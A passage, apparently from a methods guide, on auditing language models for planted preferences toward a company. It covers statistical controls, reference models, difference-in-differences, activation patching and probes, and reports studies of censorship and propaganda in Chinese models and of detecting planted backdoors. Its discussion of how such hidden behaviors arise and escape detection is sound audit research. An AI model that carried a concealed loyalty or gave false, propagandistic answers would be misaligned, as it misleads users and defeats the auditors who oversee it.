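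Nayeem and Rafiei used newer models and matched names more closely. They first checked 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida voter records, against the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 4,052 were a single token in all of them. Among 7,469 common names with clear demographic associations, 64.8 percent of those typical of White men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1 percent of those typical of Black women. Differences by race and gender remained after they adjusted for name length and frequency among voters. Frequency in the training text may differ, since history books mention men named John more often than voter rolls would suggest.

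They then formed 200 pairs of one single-token name and one name of two or three tokens. Both names in a pair were typical of the same race or ethnicity and the same gender. Within each group, they chose the pairs with the lowest mismatch:

mismatch = |difference in log frequency| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in race share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

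The race share is the proportion of people with the name who belong to the group, and the gender share works the same way.

Each name went into the same prompt about a fellowship, a job, a patient or a loan, which ended "In one adjective, [name] seems". The researchers looked at which adjectives were becoming likely at a layer partway through the model's computation. Every adjective had a weight, such as +5.00 for "excellent", +0.94 for "promising" and −3.13 for "lacking" on the fellowship task. The score was the sum of each adjective's probability times its weight. They chose the adjectives and layers using 100 of the pairs and measured the effect on the other 100. The average gaps for Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B were as follows, with positive numbers meaning a higher score for single-token names:

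| Task | Middle layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship: promise | +0.131 | −0.027 (not significant) |
| Hiring: competence | +0.072 | −0.100 |
| Patient: medical concern | +0.059 | −0.213 |
| Loan: trustworthiness | +0.051 | +0.081 |

The middle-layer gaps are all positive, but they do not all favor the person with the single-token name, because a higher score for a patient means greater concern about illness. Most of the average also comes from Qwen, whose gap on the fellowship task was 0.366, compared with 0.026 for Llama and 0.001 for Ministral.

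Two of the four gaps had reversed by the output, where the model produces its next word. Single-token names scored significantly lower for hiring at the output in seven of a wider set of eight models. An auditor who measured only the middle layer would have got the direction of the gap wrong for most of these models.

The middle-layer gaps were still highly predictable from one set of names to another, with a correlation of 0.992 between the first 100 pairs and the other 100 across all combinations of model, task and strength of evidence. Changing a name's internal representation along the direction from less to more promising or competent also shifted later choices between two candidates. This shows that the models can use information along that direction, but it does not show that the number of tokens in a name produced that information. Nayeem and Rafiei make no causal claim about token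 count because they could not observe how often each name appeared in the training data.

In a comparison of base and fine-tuned versions of three models, Llama's pattern changed little, but in Gemma-3-4B the largest gap moved from fellowships to loans. Some of that change may come from measuring the two versions at different layers. Even so, fine-tuning may be able to change an effect linked to tokenization without teaching the model anything about a particular name.

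### Matching companies and adjusting for the rest

The simplest control is to compare company A with companies whose names appear about as often in the training data and have the same number of tokens. Counting tokens is easy when the tokenizer is public. Frequency is harder to measure when the training data is secret, so auditors often use Wikipedia page views as a proxy.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested page views as a substitute for mention counts in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products, including aliases. They left out ambiguous aliases such as "us" for the United States, which would have matched every ordinary use of the word. For organizations, the rank correlation between page views and mentions was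 0.73, but it fell to 0.28 among the 200 most-mentioned and 0.12 among the 200 least-mentioned. Page views can therefore distinguish a well-known organization from an obscure one, but are a poor way to match two well-known organizations by frequency.

Asking the larger OLMo model which of two organizations was more popular worked somewhat better, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.38 in the same two groups. An auditor could try this with a closed model, although a planted loyalty might affect the model's answers about its principal's popularity. Name counts also miss some relevant information. In *LMEnt* (2025), the number of passages that mentioned both a subject and the answer to a question predicted models' performance better than the subject's popularity did.

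When close matches are scarce, the auditor can run the same prompts with many companies and fit a regression:

asymmetry = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(frequency) + b₂ × tokens + b₃ × suspect + error

Here the asymmetry is a company's average score minus the average for all the companies, and "suspect" is 1 for company A and 0 for the rest. Suppose A has an asymmetry of +0.9 and its name is 100 times as frequent as a typical company's. If each tenfold increase in frequency adds 0.2, frequency accounts for 0.4. If A's name has two fewer tokens than average and each extra token lowers the asymmetry by 0.05, token count accounts for another 0.1, which leaves b₃ at 0.4.

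Whether A's distance of 0.4 above the fitted line is unusual depends on how widely ordinary companies scatter around the line. If their standard deviation is 0.3, about one company in eleven would be at least as far above the line as A. Running more prompts would not change that, because the scatter mostly reflects real differences between companies. The estimate is also unreliable if A is far more famous than every other company in the sample, because there is then no data on whether the line continues that far.

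### Different names for the same company

A company's aliases differ in frequency and token count. Suppose A's asymmetry is +0.9 under its trading name, +0.8 under its legal name and +0.7 when the prompt mentions only "the maker of" its best-known product. These similar scores are evidence against a tokenization artifact but not against corpus skew. If the model has learned that all these names refer to the same company, skewed training text about A could affect its answers under any of them, and so could a loyalty to A.

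If the asymmetry is instead +0.9 under the trading name and close to zero under the others, the cause could be an artifact or a planted trigger. The auditor can test unrelated companies whose names have the same number of tokens or begin with the same token. If many of them get a similar boost, an artifact is likely. If only A's exact name does, a trigger becomes more plausible, though a quirk of that one name is still possible. With an open-weight model, the auditor can also split A's name into different tokens. If the asymmetry then disappears, it depends on the usual tokens, which could be true of either an artifact or a trigger.

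Before interpreting a missing effect, the auditor has to check that the model still recognizes the company. A misspelling (as in "Michael Joordan") or an ambiguous ticker could stop the model from connecting the name with A, and so remove an asymmetry caused by A's reputation.

Translation changes the whole prompt, and training text in another language may describe A differently. The auditor therefore needs to also translate the prompts for the comparison companies and compare A with them separately in each language.

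### Invented names and names too new to know

Invented names help to separate frequency from token count because their frequency is always close to zero. The auditor can invent company names of two, three, four and five tokens and use them all in the same prompts. If scores fall steadily as token count rises, frequency can't be the reason. The names should be equally plausible as company names, and there should be several of each length because any one of them may resemble a real company.

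A small 2026 experiment on code review shows why a baseline of meaningless names is necessary. Three open-weight models were given identical Python code labeled with different authors and chose whether to accept it or test it first. For Qwen3.6-27B, meaningless names raised the probability of acceptance by 0.08 compared with no label, and "Claude Opus 4.6" raised it by 0.19. Without the baseline, someone might have attributed the whole 0.19 to Claude's reputation. When the instructions were in Polish, meaningless names lowered the probability by 0.02, so the baseline has to be measured separately in each language.

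Real names that became public after a model's training cutoff are useful additions because they are realistic but should be unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues checked their features on 283 songs released after the models' cutoff. The "unknown" feature activated more often on these titles, and the "known" feature less often. But a new name can contain a familiar one. Claude Opus 4.6 was probably too recent to be in Qwen's training data, but Qwen could easily have recognized "Claude". The code-review experiment therefore also checked which names each model recognized by asking it ten times who had developed each one. A subsidiary of A founded last year would need the same check.

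### When fame and controversy go together

In real data, the frequency of a company's name is hard to separate from the tone of its coverage. A scandal produces thousands of articles that both raise the name's frequency and make the coverage more negative. If company A became famous through a fraud trial, a control company with the same name frequency may be famous for its phones. The difference in tone would then remain even after matching on frequency.

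An auditor can add a measure of the tone of coverage to the regression, but its effect will be hard to separate from that of name frequency if famous companies usually have bad press. With a correlation of 0.8 between log frequency and negative coverage, the uncertainty of each estimated effect is about 1.7 times what it would be if the two were unrelated. The most informative companies are exceptions to this pattern, such as a little-known firm with a terrible record or a famous pencil maker that has never been in court. If the model's answers are cool toward the little-known firm and warm toward the pencil maker, tone is the better explanation. Some entities have no suitable exception to compare them with. Nobody is written about as much as a sitting US president without being controversial, so for a president the auditor can estimate only the combined effect of fame and negative coverage.

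## Comparing the model with a reference model

An auditor can also compare how the suspect model and a reference model treat the same company. A reference model is one that the auditor has reason to think lacks the suspected behavior. An earlier version of the suspect model is often the most useful reference for finding out when a preference arose.

### Dating an asymmetry

To date an asymmetry, the auditor runs the same pairs on the base model, on any available checkpoints (copies that the developer saved partway through training) and on the final model. The templates, settings and grader stay the same throughout. Suppose the average scores for the merger offers are:

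| Stage | Company A | Company B | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.3 | 5.2 | +0.1 |
| After instruction tuning | 5.9 | 5.7 | +0.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 6.7 | 5.8 | +0.9 |

Most of the preference appeared during reinforcement learning, so the developer should look first at what that stage rewarded. An auditor with only the first and last rows would know that the preference grew in fine-tuning, but not at which stage. Most outside auditors have no more than those two rows, because few developers publish intermediate checkpoints, though the makers of OLMo do.

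Identifying the training stage where a difference appears doesn't establish what caused it. If reinforcement learning only brought out a tendency from pretraining, as instruction tuning seems to have done in T5 and OLMo, the reinforcement learning data might not mention A at all.

### Subtracting one asymmetry from another

The difference-in-differences is the asymmetry in the suspect model minus the asymmetry in the reference model:

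difference-in-differences = (A − B in the suspect model) − (A − B in the reference model)

In the table, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. This is also how much more fine-tuning raised company A's score than company B's (1.4 points versus 0.6).

Economists use this method to estimate the effects of policies. For a higher minimum wage, they compare the change in employment in states that raised it with the change in states that did not. The comparison depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which is that without the treatment, the average outcome in the treated group would have changed by the same amount as the average in the untreated group (*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, 2022). For the merger test, the assumption is that ordinary fine-tuning, with no special training about A, would have changed the scores of A and B by the same amount.

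Training that isn't aimed at any particular company may well change some companies' scores more than others. Training a model to admit ignorance changes its answers about obscure companies more than its answers about famous ones. Training it to be careful about weapons or gambling affects companies in those industries most. A score already near 10 also has little room to rise.

The assumption can also fail in a way that hides a planted preference. Suppose the base model favors A by 0.8 because of good press, and the final model favors A by the same amount. The difference-in-differences is zero. But if fine-tuning halved the preferences for other companies that started at 0.8, it should have reduced the preference for A to 0.4, so something has kept it at 0.8.

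A good check is to calculate the difference-in-differences for each of the nineteen comparable companies against the average of the others. If these results range from −0.7 to +0.9, A's +0.8 is not unusual. If they all lie within 0.2 of zero, ordinary fine-tuning is a poor explanation for A's result.

Subtracting the reference model's asymmetry also brings its error into the result. With forty templates, the asymmetry in the earlier example had a standard error of 0.17. If the reference model's asymmetry has the same standard error and the two are independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.24, and the auditor can't distinguish a difference smaller than about 0.47 from zero. Running both models on the same templates reduces this error if the wordings that favor A in one model also favor A in the other.

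### When the scale decides the answer

Now suppose the auditor records how often the model endorses the merger instead of grading its advice. The base model endorses A's offer 20 percent of the time and B's 10 percent. For the tuned model, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. Whether fine-tuning increased the preference for A depends on how the auditor compares the rates:

| | A | B | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
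|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Tuned model | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The odds of an endorsement are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the base model, the odds are 0.25 for A and 0.111 for B. In the tuned model, they are 1.5 and 0.667. Dividing A's odds by B's gives 2.25 in both models. The preference for A therefore grew as a difference in percentage points, stayed the same as a ratio of odds, and shrank as a ratio of probabilities.

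The effect we would expect ordinary fine-tuning to have on A depends on the scale. Fine-tuning raised B's rate from 10 to 40 percent. An equal rise of 30 points would have taken A from 20 to 50 percent. B's odds rose sixfold, and the same increase in A's odds would have taken its rate to 60 percent. B's rate rose fourfold, and the same increase would have taken A to 80 percent. A's observed rate of 60 percent matches the one expected from the odds, so fine-tuning may only have made the model more willing to endorse mergers in general.

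There is some reason to prefer odds for one-word answers. A language model gives every next token a score before converting the scores into probabilities, and the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" determines the odds. If fine-tuning widens that gap by the same amount for every company, all the odds rise by the same factor. But fine-tuning may not do this, and the argument is weaker for long answers that a grader sorts into endorsements and rejections.

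Averaging rates across templates can also distort the odds ratio. Suppose one template gives rates of 20 percent for A and 10 percent for B, and another gives 90 and 80 percent. The odds ratio is 2.25 in each template, but the average rates, 55 and 45 percent, have an odds ratio of only 1.49. The auditor should therefore estimate the odds ratio within templates, for example with a logistic regression that gives each template its own baseline.

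Graded scores have a related problem. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show when parallel trends would hold on every scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order, such as both wages and log wages. In essence, this requires that one part of the population is as good as randomly assigned to treatment and that outcomes in the rest would not change over time. (The theorem is about rescaling individual outcomes. The problem in the merger example comes from rescaling the average rates, since a single yes or no has only two values.) Companies are not randomly assigned their reputations, and fine-tuning changes most answers, so an auditor can't expect these conditions to hold.

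The data can sometimes show that trends aren't parallel on every scale. Between 2007 and 2015, the number of jobs paying about $5 to $7 an hour fell so much in states that didn't change their minimum wage that an equal fall in the other states would have left a negative number of workers at those wages. For the merger test, suppose 5 percent of the base model's answers about A are strongly negative, and fine-tuning reduces that share for B from 12 to 4 percent. An equal drop of 8 percentage points would leave A with −3 percent. In such cases, the auditor has to justify the chosen scale.

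The simplest remedy is to choose a company B that the base model treats like A. If both start at 20 percent, and A ends at 60 percent and B at 40, the preference for A over B has grown on every scale. When no such company exists, the auditor can look at how fine-tuning changed the rates for many other companies. If those that started near 20 percent usually ended near 60, A would probably have done so too without special training.

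### Why base models make awkward references

Base models follow instructions poorly and often continue a question instead of answering it. A grader scoring these continuations as advice will probably put most of them near the middle of the scale for both companies. The base model's asymmetry will then be close to zero even if it learned a strong preference from the press, and the difference-in-differences will wrongly count that preference as an effect of fine-tuning.

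The auditor can reduce this problem by rewriting the prompt as text that a base model would naturally continue, such as "After reviewing Company A's offer, the adviser told the owners to", and comparing the probabilities of "accept" and "reject". The auditor can also begin the prompt with several sample questions and answers about unrelated companies. Either way, both models need the same format. But a format that suits the base model may not trigger the tuned model's usual behavior, so the auditor should also test the tuned model with ordinary questions.

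Developers often add questions and answers, many of them written by other chatbots, to the later part of a base model's pretraining, and the public web now contains a lot of chatbot text. If somebody planted a preference for A in this synthetic text, the base model would already have that preference, and it would look like corpus skew.

The base model often isn't available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the base versions of their leading models private. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so an auditor can't recover a base model by removing part of the finished one.

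### Siblings, strangers and matched controls

Sibling models are separate fine-tunes of the same base model. They all follow instructions, and their pretraining is identical, so a difference between them must come from later training or from the systems around them. But siblings from one company often share fine-tuning data. If the shared data includes the suspect examples, both models will favor A and the subtraction will remove the preference. A sibling from another company avoids this problem. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make siblings differ, as it did with the two Llama-based models whose preferences among news sources differed markedly, so the auditor needs several siblings to learn how large such differences usually are.

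Models from other developers are easier to find, and they helped to test whether the training corpus explains a difference between names. But they are of little use for working out whether a preference arose in pretraining or fine-tuning, because they differ from the tested model in both.

A matched control is a much better reference model. To make one, the developer repeats the fine-tuning from the same base model with the same data and settings, leaving out only the suspect examples. If the original model prefers A and the control doesn't, those examples caused the preference, unless the difference comes from random variation between training runs, which can be measured by repeating the training several times. Outsiders can rarely make a matched control for a commercial model because it requires the training data. Researchers who plant a preference themselves have that data, and the planted-loyalty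 experiments described below include such a control.

Even when the reference model closely matches the model being tested, comparing them doesn't show an auditor where to look. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare pairs of similar models, one of them with a hidden behavior, and another team try to find it. In one round, the first team fine-tuned a small Gemma model to mention the detergent brand Tide in its answers about laundry. From standard benchmarks, the auditors learned only that one model made more mistakes in geography. Several methods for inspecting the models' internals also failed. The auditors eventually found the behavior through conversations on hinted topics, when the model began inventing companies with Tide in their names. In an entity-swap test, the auditor starts with a similar hint, the suspected entity, but still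 needs prompts on which the preference appears.

### Refusals in Chinese models

Researchers have used most of these reference models to study how Chinese models handle politically sensitive questions. Their tests usually compare topics instead of swapping one name, but the inference follows the same steps. Chinese rules that took effect on August 15, 2023 require AI services to restrict some political content, so deliberate training is a plausible explanation even before any test is run.

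Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

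The American models are references from other developers, so this gap alone doesn't show when the behavior arose. Chinese models may learn from different text, serve different customers or be less capable. To test these explanations, Pan and Xu examined 30 less sensitive questions, marked in a supplement, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, China's charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese and American models were much more alike on these questions. This comparison is effectively a difference-in-differences, though Pan and Xu don't call it that, and the less sensitive questions serve the same purpose as company B. A general lack of ability should have caused problems with both sets of questions.

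Corpus skew is harder to exclude, because the two sets of questions differ in more than sensitivity. Chinese web text contains a lot about Xi Jinping and, after decades of censorship, very little about a village protest in 2011. The study also counted short answers containing phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, so a model that gave such an answer because it had never learned about the protest would have counted as refusing. Pan and Xu therefore repeated the questions in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, as one would expect if Chinese training text contributed to the refusals, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

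ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the 2023 rules, refused least. This is consistent with an effect of regulation, but Pan and Xu note that the model's academic origins could also explain it. They describe their study as observational and say it does not establish that the rules caused the refusals.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its relatives

A sibling comparison gives better evidence about fine-tuning. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o on topics censored on the Chinese internet. They discarded every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B flagged as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept the roughly 10,030 that DeepSeek-R1 refused or answered with a stock statement in praise of China. Only 2.7 percent of R1's censored answers were open refusals. The others were stock statements, which a search for words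 like "sorry" would miss.

They then gave the same questions to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model as R1. V3 censored 13.4 percent of them. Six smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent.

The comparison exaggerates the gap between R1 and V3 because it includes only questions that R1 censored, which makes R1's rate 100 percent. If two models each censored a random 30 percent of questions, the same selection would produce rates of 100 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second. However, Naseh and colleagues also wrote 2,880 new questions, 30 for each of 96 topics, without selecting them by R1's answers. R1 censored more than 90 percent of the questions on 86 of those topics, so selection probably explains little of the gap. Since the two models share their pretraining, most of the gap must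 come from what DeepSeek did afterward, unless the service the researchers used to access V3 affected its answers.

Another experiment shows how little fine-tuning data can produce such a gap. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning problems plus between 0 and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The copies were otherwise identical, so this is a matched control. With ten added answers, the model censored its responses to 82 percent of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5 percent (191 of 200), while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. The censorship also spread to other sensitive Chinese topics.

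These results make fine-tuning a very plausible cause of such behavior, but they also make it more plausible that a developer caused it by accident. A developer who copies answers from another company's model could include thirty censored answers without noticing. Copying doesn't always transfer the censorship, as DeepSeek's own six small models show.

### What the language of the prompt can reveal

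Comparing a model's responses to Pan and Xu's English and Chinese prompts can't substitute for testing the missing base models. Different behavior in Chinese doesn't establish that Chinese pretraining text is the cause, nor does the same behavior in both languages establish that fine-tuning is. The reasons are given in an August 2026 study of models that process images as well as text.

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested seven Chinese models and two others on politically sensitive pictures and names. Two AI judges were used to flag answers that advanced the Chinese government's official account, for instance by calling a detention facility a vocational training center. The main judge flagged 16.0 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9 percent of answers to English ones. The rate was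 higher in Chinese for all nine models.

Pretraining could cause this, because official phrases are more common in Chinese text. Fine-tuning could also cause it, if the developer's examples of approved political answers were mostly in Chinese. Both kinds of training change the same weights, and the researchers tested only finished models, so the difference between languages doesn't show which kind caused it. Testing the base models in both languages would help separate the two causes. The rate for the two non-Chinese models also rose, from 1.6 percent in English to 6.4 percent in Chinese. Their makers had no obvious reason to teach them Beijing's views, so pretraining text may account for at least part of the effect.

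The choice of scale matters here too. The researchers compared sensitive pictures with milder ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao:

| Answers advancing the official account | Sensitive pictures | Milder pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 18.4% | 3.5% |
| Other models | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| Difference | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Ratio | 3.1 | 9.6 |

The difference-in-differences is about 9.3 percentage points, which suggests that the Chinese models' tendency is concentrated on sensitive subjects. Measured as a ratio, however, the gap is three times as large for the milder pictures. That ratio is very unreliable because one of the rates in it, 0.4 percent, comes from only two answers out of 540, so Yang and colleagues report the difference in points. With their second judge, the difference-in-differences was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

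The effect of language is similarly ambiguous. Switching from English to Chinese raised the rate by 11.6 points in the Chinese models and 4.8 points in the others, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two increases when they measured them in odds.

The study also shows why a few reference models are not enough, however many prompts they answer. Its 21,708 answers came from only seven Chinese models and two others. Even if every Chinese model had scored above both of the others, a two-sided permutation test on the models could not have produced a p-value below 0.056.

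An older version of the same product is a poor reference model because it differs in too many ways. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers advancing the official account rose from 4.8 to 33.0 percent, while refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models were becoming more open. The generations also differed in size, and the last had a new architecture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

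### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

A method from September 2026 tries to make the base model a fairer reference. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a model's activations, the numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They fine-tune the reference on about 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its activations come as close as possible to the suspect's, by minimizing

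mismatch = average over prompts of the sum over layers of ‖reference activations − suspect activations‖²

The reference model thus picks up the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, such as following instructions, but can't learn a behavior that those prompts never trigger. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten new prompts, each group on one subject, and look for groups where the two models' activations still differ.

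After the base version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained to imitate the instruction-tuned version, prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among the 518 groups of prompts for disagreement between the two models. They scored 5.0 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts on one measure and 4.3 on another. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were only 0.9 and 1.8. In eight models with planted backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 on the first measure.

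Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the procedure with the base and tuned versions of Llama 2, and the Chinese topics scored below the average for ordinary prompts. Tuning a base model therefore doesn't always produce the disagreement found in Qwen, and that disagreement is good evidence that Qwen's fine-tuning changed how the model processes these topics.

The researchers decline to infer that anyone installed the behavior deliberately. In one sentence of their appendix they claim high confidence in deliberate installation, but they withdraw the claim in the same passage. In their limitations section, they say that comparing base and tuned models cannot distinguish an installed behavior from any other effect of fine-tuning. They also warn that two separately tuned models will usually disagree somewhat on sensitive prompts because they handle refusals differently. Llama 2 is only one control,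 and its developer may have had few fine-tuning examples about Chinese politics. Adding groups on equally sensitive topics from other countries would show whether Qwen's tuning singled out China or made the model cautious about politics in general.

An auditor with access to the weights could apply the method to companies, using one group of prompts about A and another about each comparable company. If A's group scored far higher than the others, fine-tuning would have changed something about A in particular. A large batch of A's customer-service transcripts, added to the training data because they were polite, might also cause such a change.

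## Tracing the effect inside the model

An auditor who has a model's weights can also look for the parts of the model that make it treat company A and company B differently. The main tool is causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable (the mediator) and the part that does not.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to language models and explained it with a medical example. A drug for a disease gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. In an entity-swap test, the name in the prompt corresponds to the drug, and some of the model's activations correspond to the aspirin.

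Let y(A, M<sub>B</sub>) be the response when the prompt names A but the mediator has the value it would take if the prompt named B. The three effects, averaged over prompts, are:

total effect = y(A, M<sub>A</sub>) − y(B, M<sub>B</sub>)

natural direct effect = y(A, M<sub>B</sub>) − y(B, M<sub>B</sub>)

natural indirect effect = y(B, M<sub>A</sub>) − y(B, M<sub>B</sub>)

The total effect is the ordinary asymmetry between the names. The direct effect is the part that remains when the name changes but the mediator is held fixed. The indirect effect is the difference produced by keeping the name and giving the mediator the value it would have under the other name. An auditor can measure these effects in a language model by running it with each name and copying the mediator's values from one run into the other. Nobody can do the same with a patient, for example by giving him the aspirin intake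 he would have had if he had never taken the drug being studied.

Vig and colleagues used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They measured each effect as a proportional change in this ratio and tested how much of the effect passed through individual components. In a related test with sentences about two people, they examined attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. Changing 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as large an effect as changing all of them.

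### Following one company swap

*PatchLens* (2026) explains activation patching with a swap of landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt named.

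For the packaging firm, the auditor might end each prompt so that the next word has to be "accept" or "reject", and record the probability of "accept". Suppose the mediator is the set of activations at the last token of the company's name, halfway through the model's layers. Four runs give:

| Company in the prompt | Mediator copied from | Probability of "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| B | B (no change) | 50% |
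| A | A (no change) | 70% |
| B | A | 65% |
| A | B | 54% |

The total effect is 20 points, the indirect effect 15 and the direct effect 4. Copying the activations therefore reproduces three quarters of the asymmetry. The direct and indirect effects add up to 19 instead of 20 because the mediator's effect depends slightly on which name is in the prompt.

The auditor then repeats this for other layers, tokens and components. Copying at some places has a large effect in any model, so those results are uninformative. Copying everything at the name's tokens before the first layer is the same as retyping the name, so it moves the whole asymmetry. Copying everything at the last token after the final layer does too, because the model computes its next word from those numbers. A finding is interesting only if a small part of the model carries much of the effect.

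### When the names have different numbers of tokens

If company A's name is one token and company B's is three, every later word sits two positions further along in B's prompt, so copying activations from position 20 of one prompt into position 20 of the other mixes up different words. Vig and colleagues avoided this problem by using only professions that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as single tokens, but an auditor can't choose the companies' names.

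The easiest way to keep token positions aligned is to choose a comparison company whose name has as many tokens as A's. Otherwise, the auditor has to match positions by their role in the prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used section headings as fixed points and matched the tokens between them proportionally. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) labeled stretches of text by meaning, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both counted as the subject. A merger prompt could be divided into the company, the terms and the question.

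Adding up effects over all positions avoids the matching but can introduce two errors. A component that favors A at one token and disfavors it at another can appear to do nothing, and one with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token. Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2. Letting effects of opposite sign cancel changed 17.1 percent of the connections ranked in the top 1 percent, compared with 3.9 percent from using different subsets of the data.

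The last token of the name and the last token of the prompt are good places to start tracing the effect. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) patched activations between drug names in two 7-billion-parameter models. The effects were concentrated at the end of the drug's name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the end of the prompt in later layers.

### How reliable patching is

The result depends on which name the auditor swaps in. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered prompt essentially defines the task under study. An auditor who replaces A with a similar company will find components that distinguish A from its peers, but one who uses an invented company will mostly find those that distinguish famous names from unknown ones.

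The result also depends on the method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) looked for the attention heads that help GPT-2 identify which person in a sentence receives something. Replacing names with other names revealed the same five helpful heads under three measures of the effect, while adding random noise instead revealed six, four or three, depending on the measure. That is encouraging for entity swaps, but more automated searches can be much less stable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing two settings of one search method gave a set of connections that barely overlapped with the typical result (0.086 on a scale where 1 means identical sets).

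Patching can also put a model in a state that no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that the estimated effects also include interactions, which grow with the distance between the original and copied activations. This is another reason to compare A with a similar company, whose activations should be closer to A's.

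Good controls catch some of these problems. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compared each patch with one from an unrelated prompt of the same form, and with a patch to the same number of randomly chosen heads. For the merger test, the auditor could copy activations from a prompt about a third company, C. If these raise the probability of "accept" as much as activations from the prompt about A do, the mediator isn't specific to A.

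### Probes that always succeed

An easier way to look inside a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the prompt from the activations. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows how easily probes mislead. The study covers nine open-weight models from five developers. Eight of the models are Chinese, and the other is Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. For the probes, Frank wrote 24 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Hong Kong, and paired each with a control question.

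The probes separated sensitive questions from controls with 100 percent accuracy in every model and at every layer tested. But probes for food versus technology also scored 100 percent. So did probes trained after Frank randomly shuffled the labels, except at the earliest layers of Qwen3-8B. This happens because each prompt gives about 4,000 numbers, and a probe with 4,000 adjustable weights can fit any labeling of 48 prompts.

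Testing probes on new material avoids this illusion. Frank trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on the sixth. In the eight models tested this way, the probes were right 93.8 to 100 percent of the time at each model's best layer. Probes trained on shuffled labels dropped to about 50 percent on prompts they had not seen. The models therefore represent something general about political sensitivity. The exact figures are slightly inflated, because Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. Over a fixed range of layers, two models scored only 79 and 83 percent. Two of the six topics also had only one sensitive question each.

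Even a valid probe says little about behavior. Human raters read 32 answers to sensitive questions in Chinese from each of four models, and an answer could fall into more than one category:

| Model | Probe accuracy on new topics | Accurate answers | Propaganda | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% |
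| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% |

The probes worked about equally well in a model that mostly repeated propaganda and one that mostly gave true answers. Similarly, a probe that identifies prompts about company A shows only that the model can distinguish A from other companies, which any competent model can do.

### Removing the direction

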